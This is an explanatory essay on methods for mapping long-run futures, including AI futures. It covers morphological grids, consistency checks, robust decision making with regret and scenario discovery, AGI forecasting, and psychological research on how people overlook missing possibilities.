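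A normative reason is a judgement that two things should not go together. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, said that the state could give every rescue service specialised equipment, but that doing so without training would be bad policy. Some normative judgements are moral, as when officials in an Asian education ministry had to consider whether schools may assess students' moral values, and for what purposes. Ritchey wants people to label such judgements clearly, so that ethical objections aren't mistaken for facts. If someone mapping the future deletes every world in which an AI governs, because no one should accept such a world, readers who think the map shows every possible future will be unprepared for the ones left out as unacceptable.

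Each ruling deletes many configurations, so it is easy to delete too many. One common mistake is to treat an indirect connection as a direct one. For example, a group might feel that "billions of digital minds" doesn't fit with "the economy still needs human workers", because digital minds suggest very capable AI, and capable AI suggests that nobody needs human workers. If AI capability is already a separate feature, the group should judge how each of these two outcomes fits with it. Ruling out the combination of digital minds and needed human workers as well would delete a world in which digital minds exist but the law keeps them out of most jobs.

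Sometimes a value conflicts with every value of another feature, which rules out every configuration containing it. Ritchey's software doesn't allow this, so the group has to add a value such as "none of the above" or "not relevant" to the other feature. Ritchey also tells groups to write down their reasons for each ruling as they go, since they will soon forget them and others will ask.

Most models keep between 1% and 10% of their configurations. But Ritchey notes that models of the long-term future often keep a much larger share, because it is hard to be sure that something will never happen. Anyone who maps the next thousand years and ends up with only a handful of scenarios should therefore check why they ruled out the rest.

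### An example with 108 configurations

Here is a small grid for the long-run future.

| Feature | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Who holds power? | One authority; a binding alliance; many independent powers |
| Who lives there? | Mostly humans; a mixture; mostly digital minds |
| Can anyone revise the basic arrangements? | Yes; no |
| How far has civilization spread? | Earth; the solar system; many stars |
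| Does the economy still need human work? | Yes; no |

The features have 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 values, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 configurations. There are 67 pairs of values to check. The three features with three values form three pairs with 9 combinations each, for 27. Pairing each of these features with each of the two yes-or-no features gives six pairs with 6 combinations each, for 36. Pairing the two yes-or-no features with each other gives the remaining 4.

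Every configuration is still only a scenario. Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship would fit "one authority, mostly humans, no revision, Earth, no need for human work", but so would a cruel dictatorship. Other configurations look odd at first, such as a civilization of digital minds that is spread over many stars but still needs human work. Perhaps its founding agreement requires human judges. Ritchey advises keeping an open mind about strange combinations, since finding new ones is part of the purpose.

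Suppose someone rules out the combination of "many independent powers" and "nobody can revise the arrangements". This seems reasonable, because permanent arrangements would seem to require a permanent enforcer. If no one is in charge of everything, no one can stop a power from changing how it runs its own affairs, and several powers could always agree to change the rules between them. The other three features can still take any value, so excluding this combination removes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations, a sixth of the grid.

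But independent powers can be stuck because nobody is in charge. Each might want to slow an arms race, or stop replacing its citizens with faster-growing digital minds, but be unable to do so alone without losing to the others. If they can't verify or enforce an agreement, the competition could continue for as long as they exist. They might also be stuck with a treaty that divides up the stars, because every signatory can veto changes and defences are too strong for anyone to change it by force.

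"Possible but doubtful" would be a fairer mark than "impossible". The claim that some coalition will find a way out, given enough time, may be right, but it is a guess about politics among beings that don't exist yet. The word "arrangements" is also ambiguous, because each power might be free to revise its own laws while none can change the competition between them. Splitting the feature in two would make that clear. The deleted configurations include futures of endless competition, and readers of the finished map wouldn't know that these had been removed.

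### From 5,760 combinations to ten

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) applied the method to the next thousand years. They wanted to help astronomers who look for signs of technology on other planets. These astronomers have often assumed that a civilization's energy use keeps growing. In 1964, for instance, Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if humanity's power use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's output within 3,200 years.

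Haqq-Misra and colleagues used two grids, one for society and one for technology. In the first, the economy could be one of scarcity or plenty; one, a few, all or none could rule; and social life could be hierarchical or distributed. They rejected 8 of the 20 pairs of options, which left 3 of the 16 configurations. The second grid had five features, such as how far technology overlaps with the living world and where in space most of it is. They rejected 50 of its 113 pairs and kept 11 of 360 configurations. Before these rejections, the two grids together allowed 16 × 360 = 5,760 combinations. The researchers then checked whether the surviving societies and technologies suited each other and merged similar cases to arrive at ten scenarios.

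They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe the combinations and write short arguments for and against each pair. This saved a lot of time, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong, and the researchers reviewed them all and made the decisions themselves. Claude also drafted descriptions of the final scenarios, which the researchers revised.

Only one of the ten scenarios includes growth fast enough to lead to expansion between the stars, a useful reminder of other possibilities for anyone who had imagined only growth. But as with Globaia's chart, the share of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't measure how likely that outcome is.

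Some of the rejections are hard to accept. The ten scenarios include plenty only where everyone shares power and society is distributed, and they include rule by one or by a few only alongside scarcity. This excludes Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship, where a single AI rules and nobody is poor. None of the scenarios has "rule by none". In the technology grid, Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept only the pairs they gave the highest of four consistency scores, so they dropped even pairs they considered moderately consistent. A small set was convenient because they went on to describe each world in detail, down to its land use. But the ten scenarios are a selection of futures that seemed especially coherent to them, and a future they left out could still happen.

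They also made some assumptions in every scenario, including that humans have neither died out nor split into several species. These assumptions are reasonable for their purpose, but they exclude many of the futures that people who worry about AI want to map.

More recent work gives AI a larger role. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a workshop on Germany's energy transition in which AI plays all five experts, who debate and fill in a matrix of how each development would affect the others. This makes large grids much less work to complete. However, five experts simulated by one model may well share the same blind spots. The paper suggests the option of using a different model for each expert, but that would only partly solve the problem.

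### Fifteen million combinations

An earlier study produced a grid too large to read. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022; journal version 2023) set out 14 features of the development of advanced AI, including how fast it arrives, who builds it, how widely it spreads and how strong international governance is. The researchers reported 47 possible values for these features, which they called conditions, and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed people about each condition's likelihood and impact on society, rather than gathering one group in a room. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. The ratings date from a time when systems such as DALL-E 2 and PaLM were recent milestones, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

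The count of 47 conditions doesn't match the number of combinations. Kilian and colleagues correctly multiply four 4s and ten 3s to get 15,116,544 combinations, but those factors add up to 46 conditions. Their table of results and the definitions of the 14 features in their appendix also give 46. If one of the features with three values had a fourth, there would be 20,155,392 combinations, about five million more. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier request for participants, mentions 13 features and 43 conditions, so the framework changed during the project, and 47 may be left over from another version. The slip makes little difference to the findings.

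On average, respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in under 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and in over 40 years at 0.43. Only one of these can happen, yet the ratings add up to 1.51. This is partly because Kilian and colleagues told people to rate each condition independently. The periods also overlap slightly, since the first runs to 2040 and the second starts in 2035. The ratings can show which timeline people found most plausible, but they are not probabilities, so it would be wrong to say that experts gave a 66% chance to arrival in 20 to 40 years.

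This matters because Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings of each pair. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which states and companies race to develop AI, had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. That can't be the probability of both happening, because it is higher than the 0.51 for AGI alone. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.28.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues wrote a scenario for each group. In the one they call Emergence, AI improves very suddenly during an arms race, in a non-Western state, within 20 years. The algorithm apparently grouped these conditions because they all had high impact ratings. But conditions with similar ratings aren't necessarily connected, and a sudden leap could just as well happen in a Western state. Kilian and colleagues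 write that their four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures", but four scenarios can't cover fifteen million combinations, and similar scores are a poor guide to which combinations to describe.

### Contradictions among three values

Even a careful check of every pair can miss an impossible combination. Suppose the family with the restaurant can afford any two of a new kitchen, a longer lease and another cook, but not all three. A pairwise check would not rule out the plan that includes all three, because the family can afford each pair.

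The grid of 108 configurations contains a similar difficulty. One authority could govern many stars if it built the same unchangeable rules into every settlement before departure. One authority on Earth could revise its rules, and so could independent powers on many stars. But it is much harder to imagine one authority governing many stars and also revising its rules. News of a change would take years or centuries to arrive, and the settlements might have gone their own way by then. If that objection is right, it rules out six configurations. Declaring any two features incompatible could not remove these six without removing others too.

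The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the CFG scenarios, reduced 25 features to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. It checked triplets of answers as well as pairs for inconsistencies. For example, it ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement on AI safety. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, so the front-runner could not be American. It could be a multinational project, but the think tank assumed that this would require such an agreement.

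Read literally, though, "less than a year ahead" also covers the case where America has fallen behind. A Chinese company could then be the clear front-runner with no agreement in place, and the triplet would be consistent after all. American and European governments would presumably want to consider this future.

Checking triplets also takes more work. Nine yes-or-no questions have 672 triplets of answers, so reading all 512 configurations would be quicker. Nine features with four values each have 5,376 triplets, which is a lot for a group to discuss but still far fewer than the 262,144 configurations. Checking triplets would also miss contradictions that arise only among four or more values.

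Some of the worlds that the think tank removed were possible. It left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable AI models and no large-scale misuse because it considered them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. It also dropped an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not care enough. That is debatable, since states have raced to acquire many weapons that did not improve themselves. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five resulting scenarios on a chart whose axes are the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. The chart alone gives readers little idea which of the other features shaped the result.

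### Routes between configurations

A configuration describes a state of the world but not how it came about. In the simplified Shell example, a united cartel might impose an embargo and then split. Each event is possible when it occurs, but a divided cartel can't keep enforcing the embargo, so the sequence is consistent only if the embargo also ends. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that handles such cases by checking the whole sequence of events. Analysts enter the starting conditions, the events that can occur and the rules that must hold throughout, and the program searches for every outcome that a limited number of events could produce.

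In one test, the researchers described relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program found eight outcomes, which together included wars between five of the pairs. By the start of 2026, three of those wars had broken out, and no other pair had gone to war. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the test after the wars had happened, and knowing about them may have influenced which events and rules they chose. In another test, on shipping routes, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

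### Features that nobody listed

The grid of 108 configurations doesn't record whether anyone's life is good. If the values of each feature cover every case, any possible future in which civilization survives fits somewhere in the grid, but a paradise and a world of constant suffering could share the same configuration. Adding a feature for whether lives go well, badly or somewhere in between would raise the total to 324 configurations and 106 pairs.

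Checking pairs can't reveal an omission like this, because people compare only the values they have already listed. Adding a value such as "none of the above" can't reveal it either, because that covers unexpected cases of a known feature but not a new feature. It helps to take two futures from the same configuration, ask whether one would be much better than the other, and add whatever explains the difference. But this works only if someone can imagine the difference, and psychologists have found that people often don't notice when a whole branch is missing from a list of possibilities.

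Some features depend on discoveries that no one has made. Kilian and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that within a day Leo Szilard had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Someone drawing up a grid of world politics a week earlier would have had no reason to include nuclear weapons, even if they had checked every pair correctly.

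## How can a strategy be tested against many futures at once?

Most people who forecast AI have recently underestimated its progress, as Rutherford underestimated atomic energy. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd himself had expected AI to score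 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, and most forecasters expected less, but the score had reached 94% by September.

The same bias appeared in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks. But in a different survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. A planner could not have known for sure in advance which group of forecasters to trust.

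Planners also could not correct the error by assuming that everything will move faster. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasts also depend on exactly what people try to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

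Planners may therefore choose not to rely entirely on one forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term deep uncertainty for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. They took the phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had applied it to climate policy. The long-run future of AI is deeply uncertain in all three ways. People disagree about when AGI will arrive, whether abundance would make states more peaceful, and whether a world of digital minds would be good.

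### Starting from the plan

Analysts usually make a best estimate of the future and recommend whatever does best in it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper et al., 2013) warns that under deep uncertainty this can lead to gridlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast does. The paper instead proposes robust decision making, which starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan would fail. The aim is a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

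One example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The agency had not accounted for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it test the plan.

They began by framing the choice, which means listing the available actions, the uncertainties planners can't control and the measures of success, and then building a computer model of how these affect one another. The agency decided to count its plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

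The analysts then ran the plan through 200 simulated futures, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency would meet its own targets. It failed in almost 120 of them.

Next, they looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered in combination: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that seeped into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these conditions is missing, the plan should do reasonably well. This gave the agency a much more specific danger to prepare for than climate change in general.

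The analysts then revised the plan. The agency would take the same actions at first, but it would check every five years whether demand was outrunning supply and step in if the gap passed a set threshold. This change alone reduced the failures from almost 120 to about 30.

The last step was to compare the trade-offs. Adopting every proposed improvement would have removed almost all the failures but would have been the hardest plan to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 of the 200 cases. The analysts didn't choose the cases by how likely they were, so this result doesn't mean the plan has a 12.5% chance of failing.

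The same approach can show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007, the US Congress debated and then renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. During the debate, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Nobody could predict how much a future Congress would pay, so RAND analysts varied that amount along with 16 other factors. They found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

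### Finding the conditions for failure

When analysts test a strategy against thousands of simulated futures, they can't find the pattern in its failures by eye. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, describes a statistical search for such patterns, known as scenario discovery. Analysts label each simulated future 1 if the strategy fails and 0 if it succeeds. An algorithm, usually the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a "box" that contains all the futures. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, such as the futures with the most rain, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. The sides of the final box give a list of conditions, such as "rainfall drops by at least 10%".

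In scenario discovery, a scenario is a list of the features that make a particular strategy fail. Analysts who use the two-axis method instead choose the features they find most uncertain. Scenario discovery could therefore produce different scenarios for two strategies in the same world.

Analysts judge a box partly by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that it contains, and its density, which is the share of futures in the box that are failures. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide, works through an example that mimics Bryant and Lempert's analysis. It has 882 simulated futures, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 futures, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is about 51%. But the box is defined by conditions on six inputs, which is a lot for a policymaker to remember. A larger box could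 include more of the futures of interest, but it would usually also include some in which nothing goes wrong.

Boxes also fit some kinds of failure poorly. Suppose a strategy fails whenever the economy grows faster than technology reduces pollution. On a chart with these two rates as axes, the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line, which a box with sides parallel to the axes can only approximate. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* compares PRIM and another established method with a newer one that can draw diagonal boundaries, but the newer method did not outperform them.

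### Regret, and the future that was left out

To say that a strategy does well "compared with the alternatives", analysts need a way to measure the comparison. They often use regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there:

regret of strategy j in future f = best score that any strategy gets in f − score of j in f

In a future where every strategy does terribly, none of them has much regret, because no choice would have helped. Analysts sometimes divide regret by the best score, since falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000.

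Suppose a planner has to choose between strategies A and B.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of A | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Score of B | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Regret of B | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner considers only the first two futures, A's maximum regret is 20 and B's is 30. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is A. Adding the third future raises A's maximum regret to 50 and leaves B's at 30, so the planner should now choose B under Savage's rule. Leaving out a future can therefore reverse the choice.

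Averaging the scores has the same problem. Over the first two futures, A averages 70 and B averages 65. Including the third lowers A's average to about 47 and B's to 60.

Adding a strategy can also reverse the result. If the planner also had a strategy C that scored 0 in the first of the original two futures and 90 in the second, C would be a bad choice by this rule, with a maximum regret of 100. But C's high score in the second future would raise A's regret there from 20 to 50. B's regret would be 30 in both futures, so adding C would mean the planner should switch from A to B.

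### A century in simulation

In a 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues applied robust decision making to the whole twenty-first century, asking what policies could combine economic growth with a healthy environment. Their model, a modified version of Wonderland, tracks output, population and the environment in a rich North and a poorer South. It has 43 uncertain inputs. If pollution passes a threshold, the environment can support fewer people, but nobody in the model knows where the threshold is until it is too late. Each strategy covers only the near term, and simulated future leaders make their own choices once environmental damage appears.

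The researchers used four measures of success, because people disagree about what counts as a good century. Two measures covered only income and lifespan, one for the North and one for the whole world. The other two added the state of the environment. Scores are yearly rates of improvement. On the worldwide measure of income and lifespan, the twentieth century would score 2.1%, and the 1930s and 1940s would score less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between the twentieth century and a hundred years of depression and world war.

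They first tried 16 fixed strategies, each adding 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region to the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls. All 16 failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. "Slight Speed-Up", which added one point in both regions, looked good if only the North's income and lifespan counted. On the worldwide measure that included the environment, it failed in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell.

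Slight Speed-Up also did well in simplified versions of three well-known scenarios for the century, including one in which society breaks down. A planner who tested it against only those three would have approved it, even though small changes to the assumptions would have made it fail.

The researchers then tried strategies with targets. One of these, "No Increase", required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as output grew after 2010, whatever the cost. A computer search for its worst case found a future in which reducing pollution cost the South about ten times as much as it had in the past. Meeting the target wrecked a Southern economy that would otherwise have grown extremely fast, and the strategy's regret was 13 percentage points.

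"Safety Valve" had the same target but relaxed it if the yearly cost rose above 1% of GDP. In a sample of 2,278 simulated futures, its regret was above 2 percentage points in only 51. In the worst future the researchers found, its regret was 8 points because it allowed pollution to grow until waves of epidemics devastated the South.

They worked out how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be for another strategy to become the better choice, without trying to estimate how likely those futures actually were. The best alternative in the 51 futures was a set of looser targets that nobody could relax. It beat Safety Valve overall only if each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures. The 51 would then have a combined probability of about 19%, compared with about 2% if every future in the sample were equally likely. A policymaker who is confident that the true figure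 is well below 19% can choose Safety Valve without working it out exactly.

Lempert and colleagues also asked other experts at RAND for surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The experts suggested a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and care about nothing that matters to people today. None of these changed the result much. With the leap in technology, the bad futures had to be about five times as likely as the others, instead of ten, to justify a different choice. But the researchers acknowledge that with more time the experts could have found a surprise that called Safety Valve into question. They present the study as a demonstration of the method and don't recommend a policy.

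### Objections to the method

Minimising the maximum regret can give an unlikely future far too much weight. In the example with A and B, the rule selects B even if the third future has only a one-in-a-million chance. If the other two futures are equally likely, A has the higher expected score whenever the chance of the third is below one in eleven.

This problem also came up in the 2003 study, which compared five strategies over 5,000 combinations of inputs. No Increase had the lowest maximum regret, although it had high regret in many more futures than a policy of doing nothing did. Someone who followed Savage's rule strictly would have chosen No Increase over Safety Valve. Lempert and colleagues avoid this by using regret to look for weaknesses, and then asking how likely the bad futures would need to be to change the decision. This works well as long as people can at least say whether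 the true odds are above or below that threshold.

Robustness also suits some people better than others. An entrepreneur who would risk everything for a small chance of great wealth has little use for a strategy that does tolerably well in every future. Likewise, someone who thinks only a few futures are anywhere near as good as the best one might accept more risk to reach them.

The verdict also depends on which futures the analysts include, as the third future in the example shows. Lempert and colleagues therefore prefer to include doubtful ones. If an implausible future turns out to affect the result, people can examine and remove it, but they may never notice one that is missing. For the same reason, Lempert and colleagues decided against using International Futures, a much more detailed model of the world. Its equations assume that markets keep working, so it couldn't produce a future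 in which they break down.

But a computer can search only the futures its model can produce. Wonderland didn't include education, for example, so the researchers couldn't test whether better schools would help. Morphological analysis has the same weakness.

The most serious objection to using this method for long-run futures is that it needs a model and a measure of success. The water agency could draw on knowledge of rainfall and aquifers, and everyone agreed that shortages were bad. Nobody has a comparable model of the world after superintelligence, and people disagree about how to value such a world. But in robust decision making, a model only has to show what would follow from each set of assumptions, not predict correctly. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts can also use several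 rival models and measures.

This reply is only partly convincing. If every model rests on the same mistaken idea of how superintelligence would behave, even a million runs won't correct it. But people can still use the basic procedure without a computer. They could go through the grid of 108 configurations from the previous section and mark the ones in which a proposed AI treaty would fail. This wouldn't give them a regret score, but it might show that the treaty fails whenever there are many independent powers and most of the population is digital.

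### Using AGI forecasts to plan

In their RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI, though they bring together existing work and don't simulate any strategies. They recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of looking for the best plan for one predicted date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially if nobody has prepared for them. By this standard, a government should have a plan for AGI arriving within a few years even if most of its advisers expect it to take decades.

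Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess. Their suggested triggers include AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would need to revise any assumptions that depended on AGI being far away. These triggers prompt only a review, whereas the water agency's also set off corrective action. A government could make them more useful by also deciding how it would respond, such as by tightening security at AI companies.

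Someone also has to be able to tell when a trigger has been met. AI companies are in the best position to measure how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues note that the companies may not want to share the figures, because of competition and the risk of regulation. The researchers therefore suggest common standards for measuring automation, and voluntary or government-backed agreements to share the results.

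The evidence worth waiting for depends on the decision. The review recommends basing safety measures on what AI can do and whether those abilities change existing risks, for instance by making cyberattacks easier than defence. Help for workers can be adjusted as job losses appear, while investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about the timing of AGI.

The review also recommends forecasts that are conditional on policy. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show whether government action would change that chance. It would be more useful to give the chance with an international agreement and the chance without one. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, likewise combines scenario planning with forecasts from large groups of people.

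Adaptive plans work only if people have time to adapt. Safety Valve and the revised water plan both did well because people could notice a problem and change course. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, even yearly assessments will be too slow. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, in which case it may arrive before people can finish much of the preparation that the review recommends. Adaptation would also fail if an early decision produced lock-in, because people could later identify the mistake but not undo it.

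## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Morphological grids, computer models and lists of possible surprises all rely on people to notice what is missing. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly on everyday problems, and whether working through scenarios changes how confident they are. The results support using scenarios to find overlooked aims and options more than they support using them to judge how likely something is.

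### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to assess systems like nuclear plants. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". They showed the full diagram to 93 students and versions with three branches missing to two smaller groups, of 29 and 26. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall into each category.

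Someone whose diagram has no ignition branch should count ignition failures under "all other problems". That category should therefore grow by the amount that people who saw the full diagram assigned to the missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures, including those from a repeat of the study with professional mechanics.

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "All other problems", full diagram | "All other problems", branches missing | What it should have been |
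| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw a diagram of why a car might fail attributed 39% of failures to its starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those branches were missing, students added only about 6 percentage points to "all other problems" and assigned the rest to the remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also thought the car less likely to fail at all. A list of AI catastrophes with large gaps could likewise make the total danger look smaller.

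The mechanics had about fifteen years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did slightly better, moving about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference may be due to chance.

The last column of the table shows values consistent with the answers of people who saw the full diagram, which may not match what actually goes wrong with cars. Mechanics who saw the full diagram blamed the battery for 41% of failures, and students blamed it for 26%. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on what a diagram includes, but not which estimates are most accurate.

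*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a 1994 paper, compares three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may think of them but file them under a remaining branch because the categories are vague. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The experiment supported the first explanation, and the second where the categories were ambiguous, but not the third.

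Warning readers that a list is incomplete may not solve this problem, since the instructions in the original study had already told students that the branches probably didn't cover everything. Tegmark rightly calls his list of twelve futures incomplete, but that alone is unlikely to make readers think of others.

### Overlooked aims and options

People also leave out things they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a major decision. The students then ticked the items relevant to them on a longer list the researchers had prepared, and marked which of those they had already thought of.

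| Decision | Participants with usable answers | Relevant objectives, on average | Thought of unaided | Recognised only on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, ranking objectives a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students in the first two studies had already chosen a business school, so they had good reason to have considered the question before. The third study concerned a choice the students were still making. The researchers gave them a week to think, reminded them partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. They still missed about half of the objectives they later called relevant.

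Many of the missing objectives were important. In the second study, 35% of participants had not listed the objective they later ranked highest. In the third, participants gave the objectives they had thought of an average rating of 7.4 out of 9, and the ones they had overlooked 6.8.

Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. If it did, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most new ones, but in the first study the two numbers had a slightly positive correlation. A more serious worry is that almost anything on a well-written list can look relevant. In the third study, Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective to the ratings, the chance to mentor other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't approving everything, but this was an easy test because few interns expect to mentor anyone. The researchers also accepted some very generous matches between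 the two lists, which would have made the students' own lists look more complete than they were. They didn't test whether a fuller list led anyone to a better school or internship.

Simple prompts can help. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) describes three later experiments in which people listed more objectives when they saw the names of broad categories, and also when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. The extra objectives were no worse than the others. Showing people a few sample objectives helped less. The warning about the car diagram may have failed because nobody asked the students to go back and find more causes.

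Knowing your aims also makes it easier to find options. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people found fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. In the other four, prompting people with their objectives increased the number and quality of the alternatives they came up with. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) reports that prompting improved the quality of alternatives regardless of people's experience.

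If the family with the restaurant asks, "What can we do when the lease expires?", they may think only of renewing it or moving. If they ask how to keep their regular customers, they might think of sharing premises with the bakery next door. If they ask how to give the daughter more free time, they might consider opening only for lunch. Both ideas are easy to understand, but a general question about the lease doesn't bring them to mind.

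The same procedure should help people think about AI. They could write down what they want from the long-run future, compare their answers with a catalogue such as *60+ Possible Futures*, and then ask which policies would serve each aim. A catalogue can help with this even if nobody knows how likely its entries are.

### What happens to confidence

People are usually too sure of their estimates. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some number, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Companies and governments often use scenarios hoping to correct this overconfidence.

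In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast things such as profit margins and market shares. Their forecast ranges widened after they used scenarios, which suggests that they became less confident. But in a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group about forecasts 50 years ahead, on questions such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate.

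Schoemaker had no control group, and the MBA students knew more about their topics than the undergraduates did. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that either difference might explain the conflicting results. They ran their own studies with transport executives, government planners and other specialists, who were helping American agencies decide what to build over the next thirty years.

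The experts gave their opinions online a few days before a one-day workshop. They spent the morning on one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation, and the afternoon comparing the results from all the scenarios. At an ocean port, where experts considered 15 investments, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards, but they changed 198 of their 285 judgements in some way. At a state transport department, experts changed 189 of 343 judgements, but their overall confidence did not change significantly.

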